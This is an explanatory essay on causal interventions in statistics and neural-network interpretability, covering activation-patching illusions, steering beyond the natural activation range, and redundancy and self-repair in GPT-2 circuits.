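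A more flexible interpretation counts only the simplest action that sets a variable as specified as an intervention. Suppose someone wants to know how smoking a pack of cigarettes over a week would affect their heart, and researchers pay similar people to do it. If the participants also start exercising rigorously to protect their health, the study no longer answers the question, because smoking while taking up exercise isn't the simplest way to smoke. This interpretation resembles Lewis's appeal to the most similar possible world.

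"Simplest" can mean different things. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine a person choosing among six positions, three on the left and three on the right. Two of the left positions give a reward of +1, and the third, which is the nearest to the person, gives -1. In a causal model, going left gives +1 with probability 2/3. The model is correct if the simplest way to go left is to pick one of the three left positions at random. But if the simplest way is the shortest walk, the person always gets -1 and the model is wrong.

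Defining the simplest action as the one that changes the fewest variables in the model would bring back the circularity, because the model would determine which actions could test it.

Giving up either of the other requirements is less promising. Without D4, experiments can refute models that leave out some arrows, but they can't refute a model with an arrow between every pair of variables. Jørgensen and colleagues construct an interpretation that violates only D3, but they don't expect it to be useful.

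### Starting with the actions

Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, avoid the circularity by starting with a set of elementary actions and using these to define the causal model, rather than using a causal model to decide which actions are interventions. With two variables, X causes Y if every elementary action either changes X but preserves the relation between X and Y, or leaves X alone but changes the relation.

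This definition can give surprising results. Inserting money into a cigarette machine causes a pack to come out. But the relation between the day's totals, packs sold and money inserted, is different. Talking some smokers out of buying cigarettes reduces both totals and preserves the relation between them, while a small change in price affects the money but not the number of packs. So under this definition, the number of packs sold causes the amount of money inserted, which is the opposite of the direction inside the machine.

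When variables are averages, the causal direction can also depend on which actions are available. Suppose X1 causes Y1, Y2 causes X2, and a researcher studies only the average of the Xs and the average of the Ys. A researcher who can act only on X1 and Y1 will conclude that the X average influences the Y average, while one who can act only on X2 and Y2 will conclude the reverse. Janzing and Garrido Mejia infer that the causal direction is not a property of the system alone.

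We often have good reasons to treat some actions as elementary. Janzing and Garrido Mejia describe a child who puts a ball on a sloping track, where a sensor measures its speed further down. An older child may start the ball higher up, which changes the starting positions without changing how speed depends on position. Moving the sensor changes that dependence without changing the starting positions. It would be much harder to change the distribution of speeds while keeping the starting positions associated with each speed the same, because that would take two carefully matched changes.

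But Janzing and Garrido Mejia acknowledge that their framework doesn't explain why some actions are more elementary than others. Choosing the elementary actions therefore plays much the same role as choosing an interpretation.

Jørgensen and colleagues note that Janzing and Garrido Mejia's definition resembles their own single-variable interpretation, but they think requiring an elementary action for every variable is too strict. Suppose a patient's age affects both which treatment they get and how well they recover. Doctors can change the treatment but not the patient's age or how the body responds. A causal graph of the three variables would be useful because the parts that doctors can't change stay the same, yet it would not qualify under Janzing and Garrido Mejia's definition.

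### From neurons to honesty

Interpretability researchers often connect a concept to a network through causal abstraction, which matches interventions on a detailed causal model with interventions on a simpler one. On this approach, an action changes the concept if it performs one of the matching detailed interventions, so we still need to know which actions perform those. If the answer depends on matching them with interventions on an even more detailed model, the same question arises for that model, and so on without end. Woodward's account has a similar problem, because it defines an intervention in terms of causes.

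Jørgensen and colleagues accept that neural networks are an exception. Engineers built the network as a causal model, so its graph is known and setting a neuron's activation to 3 has an unambiguous meaning. Even the circular interpretation is acceptable at this level, because although other causal models would also satisfy it, researchers have an independent reason to regard the network's own graph as the right one.

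So the regress ends at the neurons, but knowing exactly what an operation does to them doesn't tell us whether it counts as changing honesty alone. Developers could try to make a language model more honest with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model on people's judgements of its answers, or with constitutional AI, which trains it with feedback based on written principles. Both are definite procedures, but they may have different side effects. For example, one might also make the model more cautious, and the other might make it more talkative.

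In an established science, experimental protocols and shared conventions often settle whether two procedures count as the same intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues think no such shared understanding exists for a language model's honesty. A causal theory of honesty therefore needs to specify, among other things, which of the model's other attributes may change when its honesty does.

The same problem can arise when researchers edit activations directly. Suppose the sum of two activations, u + v, is high when a model is being honest, so researchers use it to measure honesty. Suppose also that the accuracy of the model's answers, on some scale, is 2u - v. What happens to accuracy if honesty increases by 1?

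A natural choice is to make the smallest change that raises the sum by 1, but which change is smallest depends on how researchers measure distance. Under ordinary distance, that change adds 0.5 to each activation, and accuracy rises by 0.5. If v normally varies twice as much as u, and researchers measure each change relative to how much that activation normally varies, the smallest change adds 0.2 to u and 0.8 to v, and accuracy falls by 0.4. Both changes raise honesty by exactly 1, so researchers who agree on what happened to each activation can still disagree about whether honesty makes the model more or less accurate.

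Higher-level variables sometimes solve such problems instead of causing them. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which an outcome depends only on the sum of two variables, apart from noise, and some of the available actions set both variables at once. Under the single-variable interpretation, a model that treats the two separately is invalid, because an action that sets both also counts as setting just one, and the model then makes the wrong prediction about the other. A model that uses only the sum is valid. Unlike adding LDL and HDL, adding these two variables doesn't hide a difference that affects the outcome.

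### Does obesity have an effect?

Epidemiologists have long debated a similar question. *Does water kill?* (Hernán, 2016) examines consistency, one of the conditions for interpreting a number as a causal effect. Roughly, consistency requires that a person who received a treatment would have had the same outcome if an experimenter had assigned it to them. This is hard to check when the "treatment" is a condition such as obesity.

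In earlier work, Hernán and S. L. Taubman considered what would happen if everyone had a body mass index (BMI) of 20. People can lower their BMI through exercise or liposuction, and the effect on mortality may differ even if they end up with the same BMI. Hernán and Taubman concluded that the effect of BMI is ill defined unless researchers specify the intervention. On his website, Hernán gives the effect of obesity on mortality as an example of a causal question that people take for granted but isn't a good scientific question.

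Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, disagrees. He says that do(obesity = x) refers to a hypothetical, minimal intervention, not to diet, exercise or any other method. In this intervention, nature sets obesity to x and leaves everything else intact, including the way the body responds. He compares obesity to the pressure in a tyre. Nobody can change the pressure without changing the tyre's volume, temperature or the amount of gas in it, but it still makes sense to say the pressure affects how bumpy the ride is.

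Pearl also points out that effects of this kind help predict the results of many policies. If scientists found that smoking had no effect on cancer, they could conclude that higher cigarette taxes wouldn't reduce cancer rates.

Pearl's reply works well for tyre pressure, because the ride depends on the pressure and not on how it got that way. It doesn't work for total cholesterol in the earlier example, where the heart-disease score responds to LDL and HDL separately. Calling the intervention "minimal" doesn't determine which of the two should change.

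Jørgensen and colleagues criticise this use of "minimal" more generally. If the causal model determines which change is minimal, the definition is circular. Otherwise, it depends on a judgement about which actions are simplest or which possible worlds are most similar, and Pearl has claimed that his theory doesn't need such judgements as a foundation.

Pearl accepts that BMI is only a rough measure of obesity, which would ideally be described by many factors. This largely answers Hernán's objection, since if someone's body were described in enough detail, the method used to change it would matter little. The equivalent in a neural network is a complete list of activations, and interventions on activations were never ambiguous. The difficulty is to find a description detailed enough to make the effects of an intervention predictable but simple enough to be useful.

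Hernán's position has problems too. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that if states such as obesity, hypertension and high cholesterol can't be causes, epidemiologists will have to abandon a successful way of working and study only interventions. In an *Authors' Reply* (2016), Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce ask what an intervention is and what makes one well defined. It's also unclear how much detail a definition needs. "Exercise" could mean running or swimming, and people can run at different speeds and for different durations.

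Researchers need to specify an intervention only in enough detail that the remaining differences no longer affect the outcome. In the cholesterol example, saying how much LDL and HDL each change is enough. Experiments can test whether a description is detailed enough. Sometimes it also helps to ask about a different variable. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, which defends the emphasis on specified interventions, notes that hypothetical interventions on racism avoid the specification problems that arise for interventions on race.

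### Are the variables subjective?

Some people go further than Hernán and argue that the choice of variables is unavoidably subjective. They say causal inference can't begin without well-defined variables, so it can't supply them or show that they are the right ones. If a researcher claims that an attention head causes a model to be truthful, it may be unclear what counts as truthfulness or as changing it. Researchers also disagree about whether to divide a model's written reasoning into tokens, sentences or larger steps. Using an algorithm to find the variables doesn't remove the subjectivity, because someone has to choose the algorithm's assumptions and judge whether the results make sense.

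On this view, researchers should make their subjective choices easy to reproduce. They should describe each variable in ordinary language, use a language model to judge whether a text fits the description, and check a sample of its judgements by hand. They should publish the whole labelling procedure so that others can dispute it. Readers could then see, for example, whether "helpful" means answering the user's request or answering it without increasing the developer's legal liability.

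The advice is good, but it doesn't make causal claims about these variables subjective. People choose which variables to study based on what they want to know. Once they have chosen the variables and an interpretation, though, they can't choose whether the predictions are correct. Anyone who counts raising LDL as raising total cholesterol will find that the total-cholesterol model fails. Some variables also support correct predictions about more actions than others do, regardless of anyone's preferences.

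Careful labelling isn't enough to make something a good causal variable, either. Laboratories could agree almost perfectly about a patient's total cholesterol, and in the example it would still have no single effect on heart disease. Similarly, people might agree about which answers are honest even though different ways of making a model more honest have different consequences. To find out whether the consequences differ, researchers would have to increase the model's honesty in several ways and compare the results.

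## Can a patch change the output without showing what the model normally does?

Even when people agree on what an edit does to a network's activations, they can conclude from its success either that changing X in a certain way changes the output or that the model normally produces the output through X. The first claim doesn't establish the second, just as moving a car by pushing it doesn't show how the car normally moves.

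### A patch through a silent unit

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a network small enough to work out by hand to show that a patch can change the output without showing what the model normally does. An input x gives three hidden activations, h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x. The output is 2 × h2 + h3, which always equals the input.

The copy travels through h3. The activation h1 also holds x, but the output doesn't depend on h1. The activation h2 is 0 for every input, but changing it would change the output.

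Researchers often patch along a direction instead of replacing whole activations. Suppose someone patches along (1, 1, 0), the direction that raises h1 and h2 equally. An input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an input of 1 gives (1, 0, 1), so the average of h1 and h2 is 2.5 in the first run and 0.5 in the second. To raise the second run's average to 2.5, the patch adds 2 to both h1 and h2 and leaves h3 unchanged. The hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

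Judged by the output, the patch succeeds completely. But the whole effect comes from h2, which is always 0 in normal use. Copying h1 alone would give (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1, and copying h2 alone would change nothing, because it is 0 in both runs. Only the combined patch works, because it takes the difference between the two inputs from h1 and writes half of it into h2, and the unpatched network has no connection that does this.

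Makelov and colleagues call a direction causally disconnected if no change along it affects the output. They call a direction dormant if swapping its naturally occurring values between inputs makes almost no difference to the output, but setting it to some other value would. The direction (1, 1, 0) combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one.

### The same effect in GPT-2

Transformers have plenty of room for such combinations. Each layer of GPT-2 small contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately. It computes 3,072 hidden activations and reduces them to the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations therefore have no effect on later computation.

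Makelov and colleagues looked for a real case in the task about John and Mary. Wang and colleagues had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to produce the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to learn which direction to patch for a desired effect. They searched for one direction in the MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, and measured how far the logit difference between the correct name and the other name fell. A fall of 100% means that the two names have equal logits on average.

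| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that affects later layers | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the MLP's hidden activations | -8% | 0.0% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that affects the main name-copying heads | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

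Patching all the MLP's activations gives later layers the output that the MLP produces for the other sentence. This slightly increased the model's preference for the original answer. But patching one direction inside the same MLP removed almost half of that preference, and this effect depended mostly on a part of the direction that doesn't affect later layers by itself. In the residual stream, the three kinds of patch have roughly the same effect.

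The residual stream is a safer place to search because all earlier contributions at that position pass through it, so none can bypass the patch. Makelov and colleagues also compared their learned direction with the one that most affects which name the name-copying heads attend to. The cosine similarity was 0.78, where 1 means identical directions and random pairs typically score around 0.03.

In another test, they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found such a direction, and its effect was even stronger. A random layer has learned nothing about names, so finding such a direction isn't evidence that a trained layer has. They expect these directions to exist in most MLPs between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

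The researchers also considered whether the MLP does contain two signals about name order that normally cancel, with the patch changing only one. The experiments can't fully exclude this. But the signals would have to cancel almost exactly, and something similar would have to happen in many MLPs.

They also found directions in the larger GPT-2 XL that changed its answers to factual prompts, for example moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of each direction, and it was negligible when they patched the whole MLP.

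They advise repeating a patch without the disconnected part of its direction and checking whether the remaining part varies much between ordinary inputs. They also recommend searching in the residual stream and identifying which components write to a direction and which use it.

### Is it really an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, whose group developed DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They think such directions simply reflect how networks spread information across activations.

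Wu and colleagues argue that removing the disconnected part of a direction can make a good direction look bad. In the three-unit network, the output responds only to changes along (0, 2, 1). The part of h3's direction that lies along it is the short vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch from 5 into 1 with this vector, the output is only 1.8, although h3 does carry x.

However, the result depends on the vector's length. Rescaled to length 1, the vector produces the hidden state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so h3 passes. Wu and colleagues mistakenly say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger. But rescaling doesn't fix the test, because (1, 1, 0) then passes too. The output responds to only one direction, so removing the disconnected part of either candidate leaves that direction. Without rescaling, the candidate that works through the silent unit scores 2.6, which is better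 than h3's 1.8. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test is unreliable in this network. The test can be more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

They also argue, more generally, that inputs cause activations to vary in many directions, and nothing confines this variation to the directions that affect later layers. A genuine representation can therefore have a large disconnected part. This seems right, so finding such a part is a reason to investigate further but doesn't settle whether the representation is genuine.

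It is harder to say what counts as a part of the network. We could describe the three-unit network using a scaled sum and difference of h1 and h2 instead of h1 and h2. The output is then x - x + x, and the direction (1, 1, 0) supplies the first x. If we change that term from 1 to 5, the output becomes 5 - 1 + 1 = 5. Under this description, the suspicious patch changes a quantity that already carried x before the patch.

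Makelov and colleagues accept this about the small network, where they call the distinction between good and bad directions artificial. For GPT-2, they reply that a similar redescription would have to mix the activations of different components. They see good reason to keep these components separate, because researchers have found that attention heads and MLPs do different jobs. Wu and colleagues emphasise that linear algebra gives no reason to prefer one set of coordinates over another, and that a complex network may have several correct high-level descriptions. So a claim about the route information normally takes depends on how we divide the network into parts as well as on what happens when we patch it.

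Wu and colleagues also find the GPT-2 evidence weak. The MLP direction flipped about 4% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything, because their own work on another language model often matched around 85% of the predicted outputs. They add that a fall in logit difference can mislead, because the difference can roughly halve without changing the answer, as it does when the probability of the correct name goes from 0.505 to 0.5025.

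That example is far from typical for GPT-2. The model normally makes the correct name about 33 times as probable as the other, and a 46.7% fall in the logit difference would reduce this to between 6 and 7 times. This effect is substantial, even though it rarely changes the answer. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components usually contribute to such a signal, and that three with this much influence would reliably change the prediction.

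The criticism of the factual experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues say that such a direction may only make the model give the other prompt's answer, and probably wouldn't work for other facts. The experiment with names doesn't have this weakness, because its test sentences used new names, objects, places and sentence patterns.

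When Wu and colleagues ran the name task, patching a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 gave the predicted answer in 70% of cases, while patching one in the MLP did so in 4%. They concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order, and that this information comes mainly from several attention heads in layer 8 working together. So both groups think GPT-2 doesn't normally get this information from the MLP. On either account, it would be wrong to treat the 46.7% effect as evidence that it does, whether or not we call the effect an illusion.

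The two sides also moved closer together. Atticus Geiger, who wrote the reply with Wu, is a co-author of the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). Its abstract says that "naïve approaches" to patching along directions can produce illusions.

### Activations that no input produces

No input gives the small network the hidden state (3, 2, 1), because h2 is always 0 and h1 always equals h3. But creating an impossible state is not enough reason to reject a patch. Copying h3 from the run with input 5 into the run with input 1 also creates an impossible state, (1, 0, 5), yet that patch does use the normal route.

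*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that it is hard to patch a network without creating activations that it could not produce naturally. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. The paper proves that if natural activations fill a convex region, some swap of this kind will produce a point outside it unless the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

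Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common interventions move real activations. The first adds the average difference between two groups of activations. The second replaces an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as combinations of a few learned features. The third is a version of DAS. All three moved activations further from the natural distribution than the baseline, which compares natural activations with one another. These distances don't measure what share of interventions goes outside the natural range. Grant and colleagues also stress that the distances don't show that the methods' conclusions are wrong.

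Steering usually means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the probability that any prompt would produce exactly the steered activations is zero. We can infer little from this alone about how the model normally works, because even a difference that has no effect on later computation prevents an exact match.

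Grant and colleagues consider a departure from natural activations harmless to many claims if it does not affect later computation. For example, the state (1, 0, 5) differs from the natural state (5, 0, 5) only in h1, which has no effect. A departure can be harmful when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but can affect behaviour.

Whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim. The state (3, 2, 1) gives the same output as (5, 0, 5), so the difference between them doesn't matter if we only want to know the hidden layer's total effect, but the difference leads to the wrong answer if we want to know which activation carries x.

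Grant and colleagues construct a network that answers A if any of three hidden units is active and B otherwise. Natural A inputs activate the first unit or the second. The researchers patch two B examples by adding the average difference between A and B activations, and both outputs change to A. One patched example activates the first unit, as a natural A input might, but the other activates only the third, which no natural input does.

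A hidden pathway can also produce unexpected outputs in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, patching the example produces A in some contexts and a third answer, C, in others, including contexts where an unpatched input would never produce C. A researcher who tested only the contexts that produce A would miss the C outputs.

To reduce such problems, Grant and colleagues change how DAS learns. For each patch, they average natural activations that already have the values the patch is supposed to create, then penalise the distance between the patched activation and that average. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing the share of patches that gave the predicted output.

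In a small artificial task, training with a form of this penalty alone, without the usual objective, cut the distance between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while the success rate stayed above 99%. The learned directions also worked better on classes they hadn't been trained on. Over 30 training runs, differences in distance accounted for 73% of the variation in success on these new classes.

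These results are encouraging, but the penalty reduces harmless departures along with harmful ones. Grant and colleagues also say a hidden pathway may still be active even when the distance is smaller. Other researchers try to keep edits within the natural range from the start. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moves activations along a curved surface fitted to natural ones. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a model of natural activations that can also guide edits.

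### Steering far beyond the natural range

Steering can move activations much further than ordinary differences between prompts do. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied steering vectors that make a model perform a task, such as translating English into Spanish, when the examples in its prompt have been scrambled. They compared each vector with the natural change in activations between scrambled and correct prompts. The vectors that worked were 77 times as large as the typical natural change in one model and 26 times as large in the other.

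Steering vectors of natural size had little effect. Copying the model's own activation from the correct prompt into the same layer also helped little, producing less than 2% of the gain from copying activations into that layer and all the remaining ones. So the steering worked without recreating the state that normally accompanies the task at that layer. Shih and colleagues tested only two combinations of model and task, chosen because steering worked well there.

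*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) found a similar gap for a feature that tends to be active when Google's Gemma 2 model doesn't recognise a person or thing. With strong steering on this feature, the model declined to answer 79% of questions about unknown entities, up from 33%. This looks like good evidence that the feature controls whether the model declines.

They then edited the feature only at the last token of the entity's name. Setting it near the top of its natural range raised the share by 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Pushing it far beyond that range raised the share by 12 points. The feature can make the model decline, but there is little evidence that its ordinary values do.

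*Understanding AI from the Inside* sensibly advises treating successful steering as evidence of causal influence but not, by itself, as an explanation of the mechanism.

### Evidence of normal use

Someone who says that a model normally produces an output through X predicts more than the result of one patch. Giving X a value that it takes on other inputs should make the model behave as it does on those inputs. Holding X at its old value while the input changes should keep the behaviour the same, unless something else can do the same job. The effect of the patch should also pass through components that are active in unpatched runs. A deflationist can accept all of these claims, because they are still predictions.

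Che and Li turn most of these predictions into measurements. They copy a feature's natural values in both directions between inputs that produce the behaviour and similar ones that don't. In a third test, they disrupt an earlier part of the model, restore the feature, and see how much of the behaviour returns.

For the Gemma feature, copying in the two directions accounted for only 12% and 7% of the natural difference in how often the model declined to answer, and neither effect was clearly different from zero. In a much smaller model, copying a set of 147 features for matching verbs to singular or plural subjects accounted for about 95% of the natural difference in each direction, and restoring the features reversed 88% of the disruption. The tests can therefore detect normal use when there is good evidence of it.

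Copying a direction in and removing it can also give different results. In a Llama model, copying in a direction that distinguishes known from unknown entities reproduced 89% of the natural difference, but removing it eliminated only 7%. Other components may compensate when the direction is removed, so the small effect doesn't prove that the model doesn't use it.

A still more informative test checks whether later steps use the edited value correctly. Shih and colleagues trained language models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then changed the internal representation of the current state without changing the written text. If the model computes from that representation, the next state it writes should be the edited state with the next move applied.

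In two versions of the task, this happened in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for similar edits in random directions. When the researchers kept the edit but changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match. An edit that merely pushed the model towards one particular answer wouldn't do that.

Copying values both ways would not reveal that the patch in the three-unit network is misleading. Patching along (1, 1, 0) from 5 into 1 gives 5, and patching from 1 into 5 gives (3, -2, 5) and an output of 1, so both tests succeed completely. But h2 is normally 0 on every input, and if we hold it there while repeating the patch from 5 into 1, the output stays at 1. Copying h3 under the same condition still gives 5. This test identifies the normal route, provided we have good reason to treat h2 as a separate part of the network.

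## What do interventions miss when several components can do the same job?

Removing a component that a network normally uses may leave the output unchanged, because another component can do the same job. Philosophers have long studied this problem with an example in which Suzy and Billy each throw a stone at a bottle. Both stones hit at the same moment, and either one alone would have broken the bottle. The law often uses a but-for test, on which something is a cause only if the effect wouldn't have happened without it. By that test, neither throw caused the bottle to break, because the other would have broken it anyway.

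In symbols, the output is A OR B, with both at 1. Setting either one alone to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 changes it to 0. If the bottle broke only when both stones hit it, the output would be A AND B, and the but-for test would correctly find two causes.

Philosophers call the first case overdetermination. They distinguish it from pre-emption, where Suzy's stone reaches the bottle first and Billy's arrives after it has shattered. Again, neither throw passes the but-for test, but this time most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't.

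### Holding other things as they were

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, revises a definition that he developed with Pearl to handle such cases. It defines an actual cause, meaning the cause of one particular event, by three conditions:

1. The cause and the effect both happened.
2. We can hold some set of other variables (possibly none) at the values they actually had, so that changing the cause would then have prevented the effect.
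3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. If dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then dropping it and sneezing doesn't count as the cause.

When both stones hit the bottle at the same time, neither throw alone meets the second condition, because the other stone breaks the bottle whatever we hold fixed. Changing both throws saves the bottle, so the pair is the cause, and Halpern calls each throw "part of a cause".

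For pre-emption, he adds variables for whether each stone hits the intact bottle. Billy's stone hits it only if he throws and Suzy's stone doesn't hit. Since Suzy's stone does hit, Billy's doesn't. If we hold fixed that Billy's stone doesn't hit and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. If we remove Billy's throw instead, Suzy's stone still breaks the bottle whatever we hold fixed, so his throw isn't a cause. Without the extra variables, the model would again be A or B, which doesn't distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's.

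The same test works on a network. Suppose two components, A and B, can each be on (1) or off (0). In the first network below, both are on, and the output is 1 if either is on. The second is the same except that B is a backup, which comes on only when A is off. In the third, the output is always 1, whether A and B are on or off.

| Test | Output when both are on | Output when B is a backup | Output when neither matters |
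|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove A, hold B at its ordinary value | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Removing one component at a time gives the same results for all three networks. Those results are correct, but they aren't enough to determine which component produced the output. Removing both components identifies the third network. Only the last test, which applies Halpern's second condition, distinguishes the other two from each other.

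### A circuit that kept working

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem in GPT-2 small. Their circuit for the sentence about John and Mary works in three main steps:

1. Duplicate token heads notice at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. Induction heads, which depend on previous token heads, supply the same information by another route.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John".
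3. Three name mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Two negative name mover heads do the opposite of the third step by lowering the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this helps the model avoid confident mistakes.

They found these heads by starting at the output and working backwards, patching each head's effect along one route at a time. Then they removed all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads were now copying the name, and the researchers called the eight most influential ones backup name movers.

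This led them to test circuits for completeness. A circuit is complete if it still behaves like the full model after the same heads are removed from both. A simpler circuit without the backup or negative heads matched the model's ordinary performance at least as closely as the full circuit did, but it diverged from the model much more when they removed whole groups of heads. The full circuit also failed the hardest test, which searched for the heads whose removal would produce the largest gap between circuit and model. The search found sets that produced a gap of up to 3.09, compared with the model's original logit difference of 3.56.

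Redundancy also explains why corrupting a head and restoring it can give very different scores. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores for all 144 heads, using corrupted sentences with three different names. Restoring one of the name movers in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than any other head. Corrupting the same head in a clean run lowered it by only 0.29, which put it twelfth.

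Restoring heads one at a time has the opposite weakness, as in the "Nobel Peace" example. The heads that detect the repeated name score almost nothing when restored alone. Each ranking is correct for its own experiment but leaves out heads that the other includes.

### Self-repair in other models

McGrath and colleagues found something similar in a language model with 7 billion parameters. When they replaced one attention layer's output on factual prompts, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. They called the increased contribution from other attention layers the Hydra effect.

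Wang and colleagues had guessed that backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The model in the Hydra experiments was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. McGrath and colleagues also asked whether the layer that acts in the intact network is responsible or the layers that compensate are, and suggested using Halpern's framework to answer this.

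*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing GPT-2's three name movers lowered the average logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of their backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Also freezing the backups at their ordinary outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. The name movers therefore matter more than removing them alone suggests. But the model still preferred the right name on average, so the experiment shows that the name movers affect the strength of this preference, not that the preference depends on them.

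*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied single heads in several families of models on ordinary text. It compared how much a head directly adds to the correct token's logit with how much that logit falls when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head. The paper concludes that self-repair makes it unclear what a head's "true effect" is.

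They also found two mechanisms that involve no spare component. One is normalisation, in which the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the logits. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by less and every other contribution grows. They roughly estimate that this offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect. The other is erasure. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x.

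### Spares or counterweights?

The head's net contribution was 0.3x all along, and nothing has taken over its job. Erasure just looks like repair if we measure only the loss. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair in general works this way, through components that were already counteracting the removed one before the ablation.

They tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by having them judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their normal values to their values for the opposite kind of statement, rather than deleting them. A backup component that responds only to failure should do nothing until the change reaches some threshold, whereas a component that counteracts changes should respond in proportion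 to their size.

Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 responded roughly in proportion, 52 by counteracting the signal and 16 by passing it on. Straight lines fitted to three of the steps predicted the steps in between fairly well. In the GPT-2 circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same pattern, all by counteracting the signal.

This is good evidence against a simple switch, at least on these two tasks. It is weaker evidence that no other head takes over, because a head whose contribution rises steadily as another's falls may still do the other's job. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten heads that retrieve earlier text, one at a time, from a model with 410 million parameters. As more heads were removed, the backup response grew and the heads that suppress copying almost stopped suppressing it.

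GPT-2's backup heads also differ from one another. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four that most resemble name movers have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. Another backup head hurts performance in the intact model but helps once the name movers are removed. Rushing and Nanda add that the backup heads also copy names in other kinds of text, so "backup" describes what they do in one task.

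### Chains that don't join up

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that single interventions will systematically miss redundant causes. He also raises the problem that dependence isn't transitive. C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. In an example he takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker lives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have lived if the boulder had never moved. Lewis counts a chain of dependences as causation, so on his theory the boulder caused the hiker to live.

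In a toy model from McGrath and colleagues, the output is y = x + f, where f = -x. Changing x changes f, and changing f alone changes y. But changing x has no effect on y, because its direct effect on y and its effect through f cancel. Someone who tested the two links separately would get correct results for both, but if they then drew x → f → y, the diagram would wrongly suggest that changing x changes y.

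Mueller takes from Halpern's work conditions under which, if B depends on A and C depends on B, then C depends on A. It is enough that A can produce every possible value of B and that every path from A to C goes through B. A single head or neuron rarely meets these conditions, because information can usually go around it. The whole residual stream after a layer is the right kind of bottleneck, but it's too large to interpret.

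Keeping only the components that affect the final output leaves gaps. In earlier work, Mueller and several colleagues mapped how a small language model continues the list "1, 2, 3" with "4". Their circuit included a feature for the next item in a series, but no earlier features leading into it. Mueller later searched for what affects that feature, instead of what affects the answer. He found earlier features for particular numbers, then for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences. He also found features for numbers in citations, which suggests that a diagram including every local link would quickly become crowded.

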